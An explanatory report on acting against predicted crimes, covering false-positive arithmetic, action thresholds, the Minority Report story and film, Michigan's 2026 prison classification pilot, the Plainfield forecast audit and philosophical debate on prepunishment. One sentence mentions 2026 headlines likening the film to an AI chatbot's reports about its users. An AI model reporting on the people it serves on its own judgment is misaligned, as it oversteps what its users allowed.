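# Acting on predicted crimes: pre-crime, false positives and the Minority Report analogy

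## Terms and arithmetic of acting on a predicted crime

Pre-crime means acting against someone because of an offence that others expect them to commit. The word comes from "The Minority Report", a 1956 short story by the American writer Philip K. Dick. Outside fiction, police forces, courts, hospitals and companies make such predictions and then restrict, watch or report some of the people concerned. Miller and Morris (1987) argue in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, an essay on criminal law, that the state must weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the intrusion on the person's liberty. This requires some arithmetic and a judgment about how each response affects people who were never going to hurt anyone.

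In this report, a risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a person is to cause a specific harm within a specific time. A flag is a label that marks someone as likely to cause serious harm. It can be a score, a place on a list or a referral to another agency.

### From an offer of help to punishment

Responses to a flag range from an offer of help, through surveillance, a police visit, a report to another institution and exclusion from work, to detention and punishment. When the flag is a mistake, the harm depends on the response. Someone offered counselling or a job placement they did not need can turn it down and lose only an afternoon. Someone under surveillance loses privacy, often without knowing it. Susser (2021) points out in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* that a police visit can embarrass and demean the person and send a dangerous signal to others. Officers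 who expect a threat also approach with a vigilance that can endanger the person. A report passes the flag to people who did not make it and may not know how weak it was. Exclusion from work takes away a person's living. Detention takes away their liberty, and their family bears part of the loss.

Preventive detention is confinement meant to stop future harm, not to punish past wrongdoing, so a state that uses it does not claim that the detainee deserves it. Prepunishment is punishment for an offence that the person has not yet committed. It does imply that the person deserves it, and it adds blame to the loss of liberty.

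The same error therefore does more harm further along the range, because the person has less power to refuse and the effects last longer and are harder to undo. The order is only rough, since a lifelong bar from a profession may do more damage than two nights in a cell.

A weak prediction can therefore justify only a mild response. Miller and Morris give the example of the 1983 National Rifle Association convention, where everyone who came to hear President Reagan had to walk through a metal detector. They guess that the chance of an assassination attempt was one in a hundred million, but still think the check was plainly reasonable. They would probably also let airport staff question a passenger who fits a hijacker's profile. But they think a longer prison sentence requires a high probability of severe harm.

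It also matters who receives the prediction. Susser argues that a social worker given a list of likely offenders sees people who need help, while a police officer sees threats. If a prediction is wrong, the social worker has wasted a public service, and the loss falls on the public rather than on the person listed.

### One test and 100,000 people

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 1% would commit a serious offence within the next year if nobody intervened. This share is the base rate. A test flags 90% of these future offenders, which is its sensitivity, and 10% of everyone else, which is its false positive rate.

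| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 9,900 flagged people who would not have done the harm are false positives, and the 100 offenders whom the test misses are false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would do the harm, here 900 out of 10,800, or about 8%. Eleven out of twelve flagged people would not have done the harm, even though the test classifies 90% of the population correctly.

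The probability that a flagged person will offend depends partly on the base rate, so it isn't necessarily 90% when a method "catches 90% of offenders". The two figures are easy to confuse. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) observed in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that their fellow psychologists tended to mistake one for the other when they read diagnostic signs.

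The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the flag is for someone who would do the harm as for someone who would not. In the example, it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged person will offend. The base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after a flag are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a one in twelve chance.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the calculation round and asks how strong a test would have to be. For half of all flags to be right at a 1% base rate, the ratio must reach 99. A test that still caught 90% of offenders could then flag no more than about 0.9% of everyone else. The rarer the harm, the worse the problem becomes, with no change at all in the test:

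| Base rate | Share of flags that are right, at a likelihood ratio of 9 | Ratio needed for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 5% | 32% | 19 |
| 1% | 8% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 999 |

Pollanen puts the ratio for violence scores now used in American courts at roughly 2 to 6. Converting the scores to better-calibrated percentages does not help, because rescaling does not change the ratio if people stay in the same order. A stricter cut-off can raise the share of flags that are correct, but it misses more offenders.

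Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) used the same arithmetic early on, in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, to argue against confining psychiatric patients. They imagined a population in which one person in a thousand would kill, and a test that correctly classified 95% of those who would kill and 95% of those who would not. Out of 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 who would kill and 4,995 who would not. They asked how confining everyone flagged could be justified in a legal tradition that would rather free ten guilty men than make one innocent man suffer.

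That is a powerful objection to confinement but a weaker one to mild responses, because a flag that is usually wrong still carries information. In the worked example, a flagged person is about 74 times as likely to offend as an unflagged one. It makes sense for an agency with a few places on a voluntary programme to offer them to the flagged group first. Pollanen likewise allows for predictive models that don't deprive anyone of their liberty.

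### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a given intervention is justified. Let B be the value of preventing the harm, C the cost of intervening against someone who would have done nothing, and p the probability that this person would do the harm. Intervening gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worth doing when

pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(B + C).

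With B = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The flagged group, at 8%, is well below that. For every twelve people flagged, intervening prevents one harm, a benefit of 4, and wrongs eleven people, at a harm of 1 each. Acting on this flag would be justified only if preventing one harm were worth more than eleven wrongful interventions. If a milder response reduced the harm of each wrongful intervention from 1 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to about 2.4%, and the flagged group's 8% would be well above it.

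Physicians have long used the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above with C replaced by H, the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. They add that the threshold depends on the decision-maker's values, so two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about what to do.

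B should include only what the intervention actually prevents. If a programme stops half of the offences it targets, B falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the loss that detention imposes on people who really would have offended. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) weighs the violent crimes prevented against the number of people detained, rightly or wrongly. Detention is then worthwhile when pB exceeds C, and with B at 4 and C at 1 the threshold becomes 25%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a similar case: if preventing a crime is worth twice as much as avoiding a detention, detention is justified at a probability of 50% or more. With those values, C/(B + C) would have given 33%. Subtracting the detainee's own loss from B would fix the omission, but whether to subtract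 it is a moral question about how much a future offender's suffering counts.

Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that the loss of liberty for people awaiting trial in the United States counts in full, because the law forbids punishment before conviction. They asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Taken at face value, those answers mean that detaining someone for a month to prevent one aggravated assault does as much harm as it prevents, even if the assault was certain to happen, and more if it was not. Answers about imagined jail time are weak evidence, though respondents who had experienced jail or crime gave similar ones.

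This calculation cannot account for rights. Susser argues that flagging someone takes away their presumption of innocence in its wider moral sense, because it lets the police assume things about that person that they may not assume about others. He also argues that police face a dilemma, because if they act out of certainty in the prediction, they treat the person as an automaton with no power to surprise them, and if they act despite doubts, they use the person for the sake of other people's safety. The second half of the dilemma would rule out too much if it covered every burden, since a metal detector also inconveniences harmless people for the sake of others, but it is a much stronger objection to detention.

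Ordinary practice supports Susser on this point. Livermore and colleagues noted in 1968 that background data could already identify groups in which 50 to 80% would commit crimes within a short period, and that society left the members free until they did. A detention threshold of 20% would have put all of them in custody. Miller and Morris defend the use of predictions because judges and police will otherwise rely on unspoken hunches, but they too accept that a prediction may not extend punishment beyond what would be justified without it. A right of this sort limits the response regardless of the result of the calculation.

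The formula also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, since potential victims gain safety while flagged people bear the losses. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) observes that a decision-maker may also account for what people deserve, or give extra weight to the worse off, and either would change the threshold.

False positives can also be concentrated in one group. Pollanen compares two hypothetical groups with the same 3% rate of violent offending, one of them more heavily policed, so its harmless members have more entries on their records. The same test wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless people in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group. As a result, 64% of flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. The example isolates the effect of heavier policing on people's records, and real groups will differ in other ways.

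Automation spreads any such bias to more people. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) compares a prejudiced caseworker with an automated rule that applies the same prejudice in thirty offices. The caseworker handles about 3,000 people a year, some of whom might manage to avoid that caseworker. The rule could affect 900,000 people a year, and they would have no way to avoid it.

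### How a probability can be "false"

Suppose an assessor gives a woman a 20% chance of committing a violent offence within a year, and she commits none. This does not refute the estimate, which implied an 80% chance that she would not offend. An offence would not have confirmed it either. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) attributes the difficulty to each person supplying at most one outcome. Testing the assessor requires many cases. The 20% scores are calibrated if about 20 in every 100 people who receive them go on to offend.

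Even a calibrated figure describes a group. Suppose that 20% of nineteen-year-old men with one arrest offend within a year, but only 5% of those with a steady job do. A man who fits both descriptions has two probabilities, each correct for its group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people move from a group's frequency to an individual's probability without justifying the step. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats the problem as less serious, holding that one can simply choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups of interest. That may satisfy an institution with thousands of cases, but it is less satisfying to the man with the job, who wants to know why the institution is interested in the wider group.

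Miller and Morris doubt that "false positive" is the right phrase. They compare people predicted to be dangerous to the unexploded bombs that kept turning up in postwar London. The bombs had to be moved and made safe, and although very few went off, nobody concluded that the rest had been harmless. On their account, a prediction of dangerousness describes a present condition, membership of a group with a certain rate of violence, so it can be accurate even if no violence follows. The analogy works for the group estimate but less well for the individual, because virtually all of the bombs could have exploded, whereas Miller and Morris concede that some "eternally docile individual" might fit a high-risk profile through bad luck.

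The 20% estimate may have been sound even if the intervention targeted someone who would not have committed the crime. "False positive" is a useful name for that person, as long as it describes what they would have done and doesn't imply that the estimate was wrong.

Intervention, though, makes it hard to establish what someone would have done. A man who would have offended if he had not been detained has the same record as a man who would never have offended, a year without a crime. Researchers can count false positives directly only among people whom an institution flagged but left free, or released against its own judgement, and those people may differ from the ones it kept. Pollanen notes that judges tend to detain the defendants who seem most dangerous, so the rate of offending among those released may understate the rate in the whole group.

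## The Minority Report story and its use as an analogy

Steven Spielberg adapted Dick's story into the film *Minority Report* in 2002. In both, a police department arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. The predictions go wrong in different ways, though, so the story and the film support different arguments.

### Two plots

In the story, the Precrime department has been running for thirty years. Three mutants, called precogs, babble about the future, and a computer turns the babble into punched cards with the names of an offender and a victim. When the three reports differ, the computer accepts the version that two of them share, called the majority report, and the third is the minority report. The police send the named offenders to a detention camp. John Anderton, who founded the department, says that it has cut felonies by 99.8%, but admits that the people in the camp have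 broken no law.

Then a card names Anderton as the future killer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. Anderton looks for a minority report and finds one, but the precogs had produced their reports in sequence. The first precog foresaw that Anderton would kill Kaplan. The second foresaw that he would read the first report and decide against it. The third foresaw that he would also read the second report, learn that Kaplan meant to use it to discredit Precrime in public so that the army could take over, and kill Kaplan after all. The computer had counted the two reports of a killing as a majority, although they described different chains of events. Anderton shoots Kaplan at an army rally to save the department, and the authorities banish him to another planet.

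This loop depends on Anderton's job, because he sees the cards and ordinary suspects do not. He therefore warns his successor that the same thing could happen to him. Dick leaves open the possibility that the precogs were right about nearly everyone in the camp.

Spielberg's film is set in Washington in 2054, where Precrime has been running for six years and deals only with murder. Officers put the people they arrest into a coma and imprison them indefinitely. The precogs foresee Anderton, now the department's chief, shooting a stranger called Leo Crow. Anderton kidnaps the most gifted precog to search her memory for a minority report, but finds none. In Crow's hotel room he finds photographs suggesting that Crow abducted his son. He nearly shoots Crow, then decides to arrest him. But someone has hired Crow to plant the photographs, and his family will get the money only if he dies. In the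 struggle that follows, the gun goes off and kills Crow.

The law professor Daniel Solove, who compares the two plots in an essay on his TeachPrivacy blog, reads the film's prediction as accurate but incomplete. The precogs saw the shooting but not what Anderton intended. Murder requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, so relying on their accurate vision of the shooting would have meant condemning a man who had decided not to commit murder.

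Solove draws on Robert Batey's 2004 article *Minority Report and the Law of Attempt*. Batey calls the absence of a real minority report in the film "the ultimate betrayal of Dick's story". He suggests the story may be best understood as illustrating how measuring something changes it, since each report alters the behaviour the next one has to predict.

Gary Goldman, who wrote the first screenplay, made a related complaint in an interview when the film came out (Koornick 2002, *The Minority Report on "Minority Report"*). He said that Spielberg took free will for granted and treated the system as bad because it violated the constitution. Goldman thought Dick was willing to suppose that the system worked, in which case people would have to get used to new ideas about justice.

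### Precrime and the law of attempt

Batey writes about the law of attempt, under which courts already punish people for crimes that the police prevented. A commenter on *Precrime Never Pays*, a post on a University of Kent law seminar's blog, had assumed that such punishment was a legal fiction and credits Batey with correcting the mistake.

Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, compares two cases. In one, precogs report that John is plotting to murder his former wife, and officers arrest him at his apartment for "future murder". In the other, John's friends report the plot, and detectives follow him to her house and arrest him with a gun in his hand for attempted murder. Greene argues that both arrests can rest on what John would have done if nobody had stopped him. The precogs and the detectives supply different evidence of this.

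Greene finds support in the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states borrow from. For attempted murder, it requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards the killing, such as lying in wait, but it excuses anyone who completely and voluntarily abandons the plan. This exception makes sense if the step matters mainly as evidence of what the person would have gone on to do. Greene acknowledges another reading, in which the intention and the step are themselves the crime and abandoning the plan only makes punishment inappropriate. His argument requires only that both readings are plausible and that some real convictions fit his.

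The comparison with attempt works for John because he has a plan. When Anderton's name comes up, in both plots, he does not even know the victim, so he has formed no intention and taken no step towards the crime. The law of attempt could not apply to him then, or to someone whose only connection with a future crime is a high risk score. Greene has shown that part of Precrime's work already exists in ordinary law, but it is the part with the strongest evidence about the individual.

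### How people have used the comparison

Criminologists borrowed little from the story beyond the word "pre-crime". Lucia Zedner's *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007) used it to describe a shift from a justice system that responds to wrongs towards one that tries to forestall risks. Jude McCulloch and Dean Wilson's *Pre-crime* (2016) argues that the practice separates punishment from crime by treating hypothetical offences as if they had already happened. Used this way, the word describes when the state acts, so it applies even when the predictions are poor.

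Others used the plot to criticise particular policies. Spielberg connected the film with the freedoms Americans were giving up after the attacks of September 2001. According to the University of Kent post, the legal scholar William MacNeil compared Precrime with the Bush administration's case for striking at threats before they materialised, and the precogs with intelligence agencies. In 2020 the *Tampa Bay Times* compared the film to a Florida sheriff's programme that repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of people on a list. Hideyuki Matsumi and Solove write in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that nobody yet lives in the world of the film, but that societies are "well along the path toward it".

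People who advise the police have tried to counter the comparison. *Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide by Walter Perry and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists common myths about the method, including the myth that the computer knows the future. It explains that the software estimates the risk of events but does not foresee them.

Some critics of predictive policing also dislike the comparison. Carlo Gatti, a doctoral researcher in law, complains in the University of Turku's *'Crime before it happens'* that utopian and apocalyptic fantasies make it harder to understand what the police are doing. The tools he describes are mundane scores for people or areas, based on decades-old theories about the causes of crime. He would rather ask who commands the police and who owns the software. Unlike RAND, whose objection reassures the public about the technology, Gatti worries that fascination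 with it leaves the institutions with too little scrutiny.

### Michigan's prisons in 2026

Some recent comparisons with Minority Report concern prison security levels. In December 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections began piloting a classification system, developed with the non-profit technology organisation Recidiviz, in selected men's prisons. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, explains that a prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and whether he can take vocational training or higher education. The department used to reassess prisoners with information collected at scheduled intervals. The new system uses data that staff can analyse continuously, and the department expects it to predict violence about 30% more accurately.

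News outlets described the software used in Michigan prisons in different ways. On the morning of 29 October, a Detroit television station published Nissen's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* (2026). By late afternoon it had changed the headline to *Michigan prisons turn to software to determine inmate potential for violence*. Wilkins's *Prisons Using AI to Predict When Incarcerated People Will Commit Future Crimes* (2026) appeared three days later. On 5 November, the Serbian outlet Trender announced that a prison would try out the plot of *Minority Report*, with artificial intelligence replacing the three prophets, in *Scenario filma „Minority Report“ biće isproban u jednom zatvoru* (2026). Headlines in 2026 also compared the film to reports about users by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

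Recidiviz replied that it does not use AI to classify prisoners. In *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, Knutsson (2026) calls the AI claims misleading and describes the system as a rules-based algorithm. The confusion is understandable because Recidiviz does advertise AI in its wider set of prison tools, as Cartwright notes.

Whether the tool is a points table on paper or a neural network matters less to a prisoner, though, than the argument over it suggests. Both can have the same false positive rate, and a man wrongly placed at a higher level loses the same freedom of movement either way. Heidi Washington, the department's director, calls the new tool "dynamic" and "objective", but a prisoner can't tell from either description how often it is wrong.

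He could not learn this from the 30% figure either. The department did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the number. If the share of correct flags rose from 10% to 13%, that would be a 30% improvement, but 87% of flags would still be wrong. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives the figure as a goal of reducing the risk of violence by 30%, which is a different claim because better predictions reduce violence only if staff use them well.

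The film fits this case badly in other respects. The men are already serving sentences, and a prison has to house them at some level of security with or without a forecast. The pilot is also meant to test the tool before the state considers using it more widely. But a man can still lose his place on a course because he was classified on the basis of an assault he was never going to commit. Cartwright also lists several questions that the department has not answered in public, including whether staff can override a classification and how the state will detect bias.

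### Near-certainty and the Plainfield audit

Dick's characters treat the cards as almost infallible, and readers usually accept this for the sake of the plot. But the 99.8% in the story is the fall in felonies, which doesn't show how often the cards are right, since locking up half the population at random would also cut crime sharply. Real forecasts are far less reliable than the cards are supposed to be. In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, carried out a rare direct check. They obtained 23,631 forecasts that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had produced for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime and a location. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime of that type later reported to the police. The success rate was 0.6%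 for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

Sankin and Mattu counted only forecasts for locations that officers had not patrolled, so deterrence by patrols cannot explain the misses. Unreported crimes would have counted as misses, so the true hit rate is somewhat higher. Crime is also very rare in any one small area during any one shift, so even an excellent map would usually be wrong. Judging whether Geolitica's map was better than a random one, or than a local officer's guess, would require comparing their hit rates. A captain in Plainfield told The Markup that the department had hardly used the software and had dropped it.

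Geolitica flagged places, not people, so its hit rate cannot be applied to scores for individuals. A wrong forecast usually did less harm than wrongly flagging a person, since it sent a patrol to a quiet street, though residents of streets that were flagged repeatedly may disagree. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, cites the audit as part of a recent interest in whether predictive policing works at all, after years of research that focused on its bias.

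### A vision of one man, or statistics about many

The precogs see a particular man killing a particular victim, whereas a risk score combines facts about a man with the records of other people who resemble him. Solove thinks this makes real practice worse than the film, because courts that rely on such scores punish people for crimes that others have committed. He is right that a score does not show the man committing the predicted crime, but he overstates the case. A score usually includes the man's own record, and a jury that believes a witness also relies partly on what people know about witnesses in general.

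The comparison also leaves out bias. SparkNotes' *critical context*, a study guide to the story, points out that the precogs do not appear to use race, class or any other personal information. Their errors would not fall more heavily on one neighbourhood than on another. Dick's plot has no counterpart to Pollanen's two hypothetical groups, which have equal rates of violence but are policed unequally, so a critic who relies on the plot may never ask who bears the mistakes.

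Precrime's only response to a prediction is to lock the person up. Real agencies' responses range from offering help to detention, and an agency that doesn't arrest anyone can truthfully deny that it resembles the film. But a person can still lose a job or a place on a prison course because of a prediction, and may never learn the reason, whereas Anderton knew that his name had come up. Gatti observes that the output of predictive policing goes to officers and not to the person concerned, who receives no formal decision to appeal against.

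The story takes its title from a hidden dissent. In the film, the authorities purge minority reports from the record to protect the precogs' reputation. Risk scores have no such hidden dissent, though the idea appeals to anyone accused by a machine because it implies that a file exists that would clear them. If a man's score is 20%, it already includes the 80% chance that he won't offend. He would do better to demand a table of how often people with his score went on to offend. Institutions can withhold that too, and Gatti notes that vendors mostly sell the software as a trade secret.

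### Matsumi and Solove's four problems

Matsumi and Solove make a case against predictions about people that does not need precogs. Solove summarises it as four problems.

They call the first of these fossilization. Predictions based on someone's past make that past harder to escape. A man arrested twice at nineteen may still have a higher risk score at thirty-five because of those arrests. This doesn't happen in Dick's story, because the precogs never look at anyone's record.

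Unfalsifiability here means that nobody can prove a prediction false before the predicted time arrives. The law lets people contest a claim mainly by showing that it is false, so someone predicted to commit a crime has little to say in their own defence. In the film, Anderton runs instead of arguing. Good calibration across thousands of cases would not help one person show that the score was wrong about them.

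The preemptive intervention problem is that an institution can't check a forecast after acting on it. Early in the film, Anderton answers this by rolling a ball along a surface towards Witwer, an investigator, who catches it at the edge. Anderton says the ball was going to fall even though Witwer stopped it. He is right about the ball, but people know it would have fallen because they have seen many balls fall. Precrime has no similar experience with suspects because it arrests them all. The forecasts in Plainfield could be tested only because officers left the predicted locations alone.

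A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts. Anderton would not have gone looking for Crow if the precogs had not predicted that he would kill him. Outside fiction, officers who closely watch a man flagged as a likely offender will find offences they would have missed in his neighbour. An employer who turns him away because of the flag may leave him with less reason to stay out of trouble.

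These last two problems distort an agency's statistics in opposite directions. Detention makes forecasts look less accurate by preventing some offences that would have happened, while extra surveillance makes them look more accurate by adding to the offences on record. An agency that both watches and detains the people it flags can learn very little from its own figures about how accurate its forecasts are.

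Solove concludes that institutions should not use such predictions in most circumstances. The four problems he identifies are strong objections to detention or a longer sentence, but much weaker ones to an offer of help, which a person can refuse without disproving the forecast.

### Free will and error

Both plots depend on whether Anderton can choose differently, which draws attention to free will, but the usual problem with real predictions is that they are wrong. In the earlier worked example, eleven out of twelve flagged people would not have offended. They had no need to change their minds, because they were never on course to commit a crime. Critics who respond to a risk score by insisting that people can always change their minds concede too much, because this suggests that the person was planning a crime.

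The film contains an ordinary error, though it gets less attention than Anderton's choice. Lamar Burgess, the director of Precrime, once hired a man to kill a woman, let the police prevent it, and then killed her himself in the same way. The technicians mistook the precogs' second vision for an echo of the first and deleted it. This false negative came from a data-cleaning routine that Burgess, as an insider, knew how to exploit. An auditor could have found the error without settling any question about free will.

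Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that if false positives were the only objection to acting on predictions, a better tool would remove it, and agencies regularly promise better tools. Dick imagined a tool that hardly ever failed, so readers have to decide whether they would still object. Matsumi and Solove would, because they hold that punishing people based on the film's predictions crosses an ethical line, even though they accept that those predictions are more accurate than a criminal trial might be. If Goldman is right, Dick was less sure. Philosophers still disagree about whether certain knowledge of a crime would justify punishing it in advance, and a lower error rate in Michigan or Plainfield would not settle that dispute.

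## Punishing a crime that is certain to happen

The police in Dick's story arrest people to stop the crimes that the cards predict. In 1992 Christopher New, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, published *Time and Punishment*, a short paper about a case in which the police punish a man for an offence they know he will commit, and then let him commit it. New argued that if the police really knew, they would be doing nothing wrong. Most of the philosophers who replied thought he was mistaken, but they disagreed about why.

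Some objections to prepunishment would disappear if the police could predict crimes perfectly, so they are about the quality of the evidence. Others would also forbid the police to prevent a crime without punishing anyone, for instance by parking a patrol car across the road, and most critics of prepunishment don't want to forbid that. A good objection to prepunishment itself has to hold even when the prediction is certain, while still allowing this kind of prevention.

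### Algy's speeding ticket

Algy, an eccentric driver, intends to break the speed limit at 10:31 the next morning on Wilderness One, a remote Alaskan highway that radar covers but the police do not patrol. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, quotes the offer Algy makes by radio to Ben, a traffic policeman. Algy will pay the fixed penalty if Ben issues it before the offence, but will leave the country and pay nothing if Ben waits until afterwards. Both men know that Algy will carry out his plan. Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) gives the rest of the case. Ben writes a ticket with the next day's date, takes it to Algy's house, gets a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it at once, and Algy speeds the next morning as planned.

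New's reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The state may punish someone for an offence, with the usual penalty, if it knows beyond reasonable doubt that the person commits it.
2. It makes no moral difference whether the offence lies in the past or the future.
3. Ben knows beyond reasonable doubt that Algy will speed.
4. So Ben may fine Algy today.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012), a blog post that reconstructs the paper, separates its claim that the timing of a punishment is morally neutral from its claim that only our ignorance of the future stops us from punishing in advance. The second claim is bolder, because someone could agree that timing does not matter in itself and still object that prepunishment would fail to deter. Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, quotes New's concession that we may never have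 the knowledge we would need. New thought the moral question worth asking anyway. He also pointed out that courts convict people of past crimes without being certain, and he required no more certainty about future ones. In his example, Algy has a record of speeding and has announced when and where he will do it again.

New argued that Ben is punishing Algy for speeding, not for planning to speed, because Ben imposes the normal fine for speeding and puts speeding on Algy's record. He was answering an objection he expected from readers, since the law does punish some plans, such as conspiracies. Ben isn't punishing an attempt either, because Algy has announced that he intends to speed but has taken no substantial step towards doing so.

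One objection is that Algy is innocent when Ben fines him. New replies that "innocent" can mean never committing the offence or not having committed it yet. Everyone agrees that the state must not punish people who never offend. New thinks this is because they never upset the moral balance that punishment restores, whereas Algy will upset it tomorrow. He compares the fine to the price of a television, which a buyer can pay before or after delivery.

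The case is easier to accept than the principle behind it, because Algy volunteers to be punished and the punishment is only a small fine, which looks rather like a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman (2023), in *What’s Wrong with Prepunishment?*, changes both features. Ben has Algy arrested against his will and jails him for a night, knowing that Algy will speed the next morning and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards. Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, imagines that Algy has not yet formed the intention to speed and has no idea that he will.

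In *Beyond Minority Report*, Williams describes a harsher case. Precogs predict, with 99% probability, that a man named Charles will give a random stranger a black eye for fun, whatever the police do, and will then escape for good. The police cannot find Charles, but they can cause him pain today through a chip in his brain. Williams expects most people to think that doing so would be wrong, and not only because of the 1% chance that the prediction is wrong. But if New's principle is sound, it should apply to Charles as well as Algy.

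### A chance to stay innocent

Saul Smilansky answered New in *The Time to Punish* (1994). He accepted that we might know beyond reasonable doubt what Algy will do, but objected that Algy can still decide not to speed. Greene quotes his phrase for this, a "window of moral opportunity", which is open before an offence and closed after it. By fining Algy today, Ben fails to respect him as someone who is still innocent and able to remain so.

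New replied in 1995 that giving Algy more time makes sense only if Ben does not know how Algy will use it. Unlike Anderton in the film, Algy will not change his mind, so waiting for him to do so would be an empty gesture.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) describes New's further argument that Ben respects Algy by taking him at his word about what he means to do, whereas expecting him to back out would treat him as weak-willed. New also argues that we can respect people by rewarding them in advance. If commanders had known that kamikaze pilots would complete their missions, they could have decorated them before take-off without disrespecting their power of choice. The comparison with rewards is weaker than it looks because, as the post notes, people usually demand stronger reasons for harming someone than for benefiting him. Imprisoning someone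 prematurely is an injustice, which is more serious than the embarrassment of awarding a medal too early.

New and Smilansky do not need to disagree about free will. Williams explains that foreknowledge does not take away a person's choice. If the police know that Charles will hit someone, then he will, but it doesn't follow that he must. He will do it because he chooses to, and the police are right only because he makes that choice. So Smilansky can be right that Algy could still refrain, even if New is right that he won't.

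Kaiserman tries to show that the power to refrain cannot matter as much as Smilansky thinks. Suppose Algy owns a time machine that he will never use. He could go back and burn his car before he sped last week, but nobody would cancel his fine because of that. The power to make an offence not happen therefore doesn't protect a person from punishment for it. This is clever, but it leaves out that the law still forbids Algy to speed tomorrow, and he can still obey. Ben has to tell him not to speed and fine him for speeding in the same visit.

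Smilansky's objection holds even if prediction is perfect, because Algy has still done nothing, however sure Ben is. But it may forbid too much. If respect requires Ben to leave Algy free to change his mind until the last moment, then Ben isn't allowed to take Algy's car keys either. Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky’s alleged refutation of compatibilism*, reads Smilansky as objecting to punishment whether or not it prevents the crime, because in both cases the person has no opportunity to change her mind. Lake makes a better distinction. He says that we should prevent the crime if we can, and that only punishing Algy in advance treats him as a mere object. On that version, Algy has a right not to be blamed for speeding before he has done it, but no right to an uninterrupted chance to speed.

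### Moral luck

In *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck*, Statman (1997) argues that New's argument seems less paradoxical once readers see that it relies on rejecting moral luck. Moral luck is the idea that people can deserve more or less blame because of things outside their control. If two drivers look at their phones and one of them kills a child who runs into the road, someone who rejects moral luck thinks both are equally to blame. Whether Algy speeds also depends partly on luck, such as whether his car starts. If luck cannot affect what he deserves, Ben has no reason to wait for the offence.

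Statman objects that New does not take his argument far enough, because luck also determines whether someone ever meets the circumstances in which he would form a criminal intention. A consistent opponent of moral luck would therefore allow punishment for bad character alone, before the person intends any crime. Statman ends with a Talmudic idea that we might punish a child who has not yet sinned, to save him from sinning later.

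Tomlin doubts that this is prepunishment at all. On Statman's view, the future crime is only evidence of what the person is like now, and a man who would kill in circumstances that never arise deserves the same as a man who kills. New, by contrast, treats the date of the offence as irrelevant but still requires the offence, so if Algy's car fails to start and he never speeds, Ben has fined a man who committed no offence. Rejecting moral luck would lead to prepunishment, but with a much worse consequence, since the state could then punish any number of people who will never hurt anyone. Even perfect predictions of crime would not protect them, because they would be punished for what they are like now and not for anything they were going to do.

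### Determinism and the perfect predictor

Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argues that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment. Compatibilists think that people can act freely and deserve blame even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including everything people do. They usually add that the truth of determinism would make no real difference to morality. Smilansky concludes that their view is far more radical than they admit.

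In Beebee's restatement, Smilansky's argument begins by assuming determinism and complete predictability. The police know that a woman will commit a crime in a week. According to the compatibilist, she will commit it of her own free will and deserve punishment for it. The police don't need to wait in case she changes her mind, because everyone already knows that she won't. Yet according to common sense, they should wait out of respect for her. Smilansky concludes that determinism makes a moral difference and that compatibilists are wrong to deny it.

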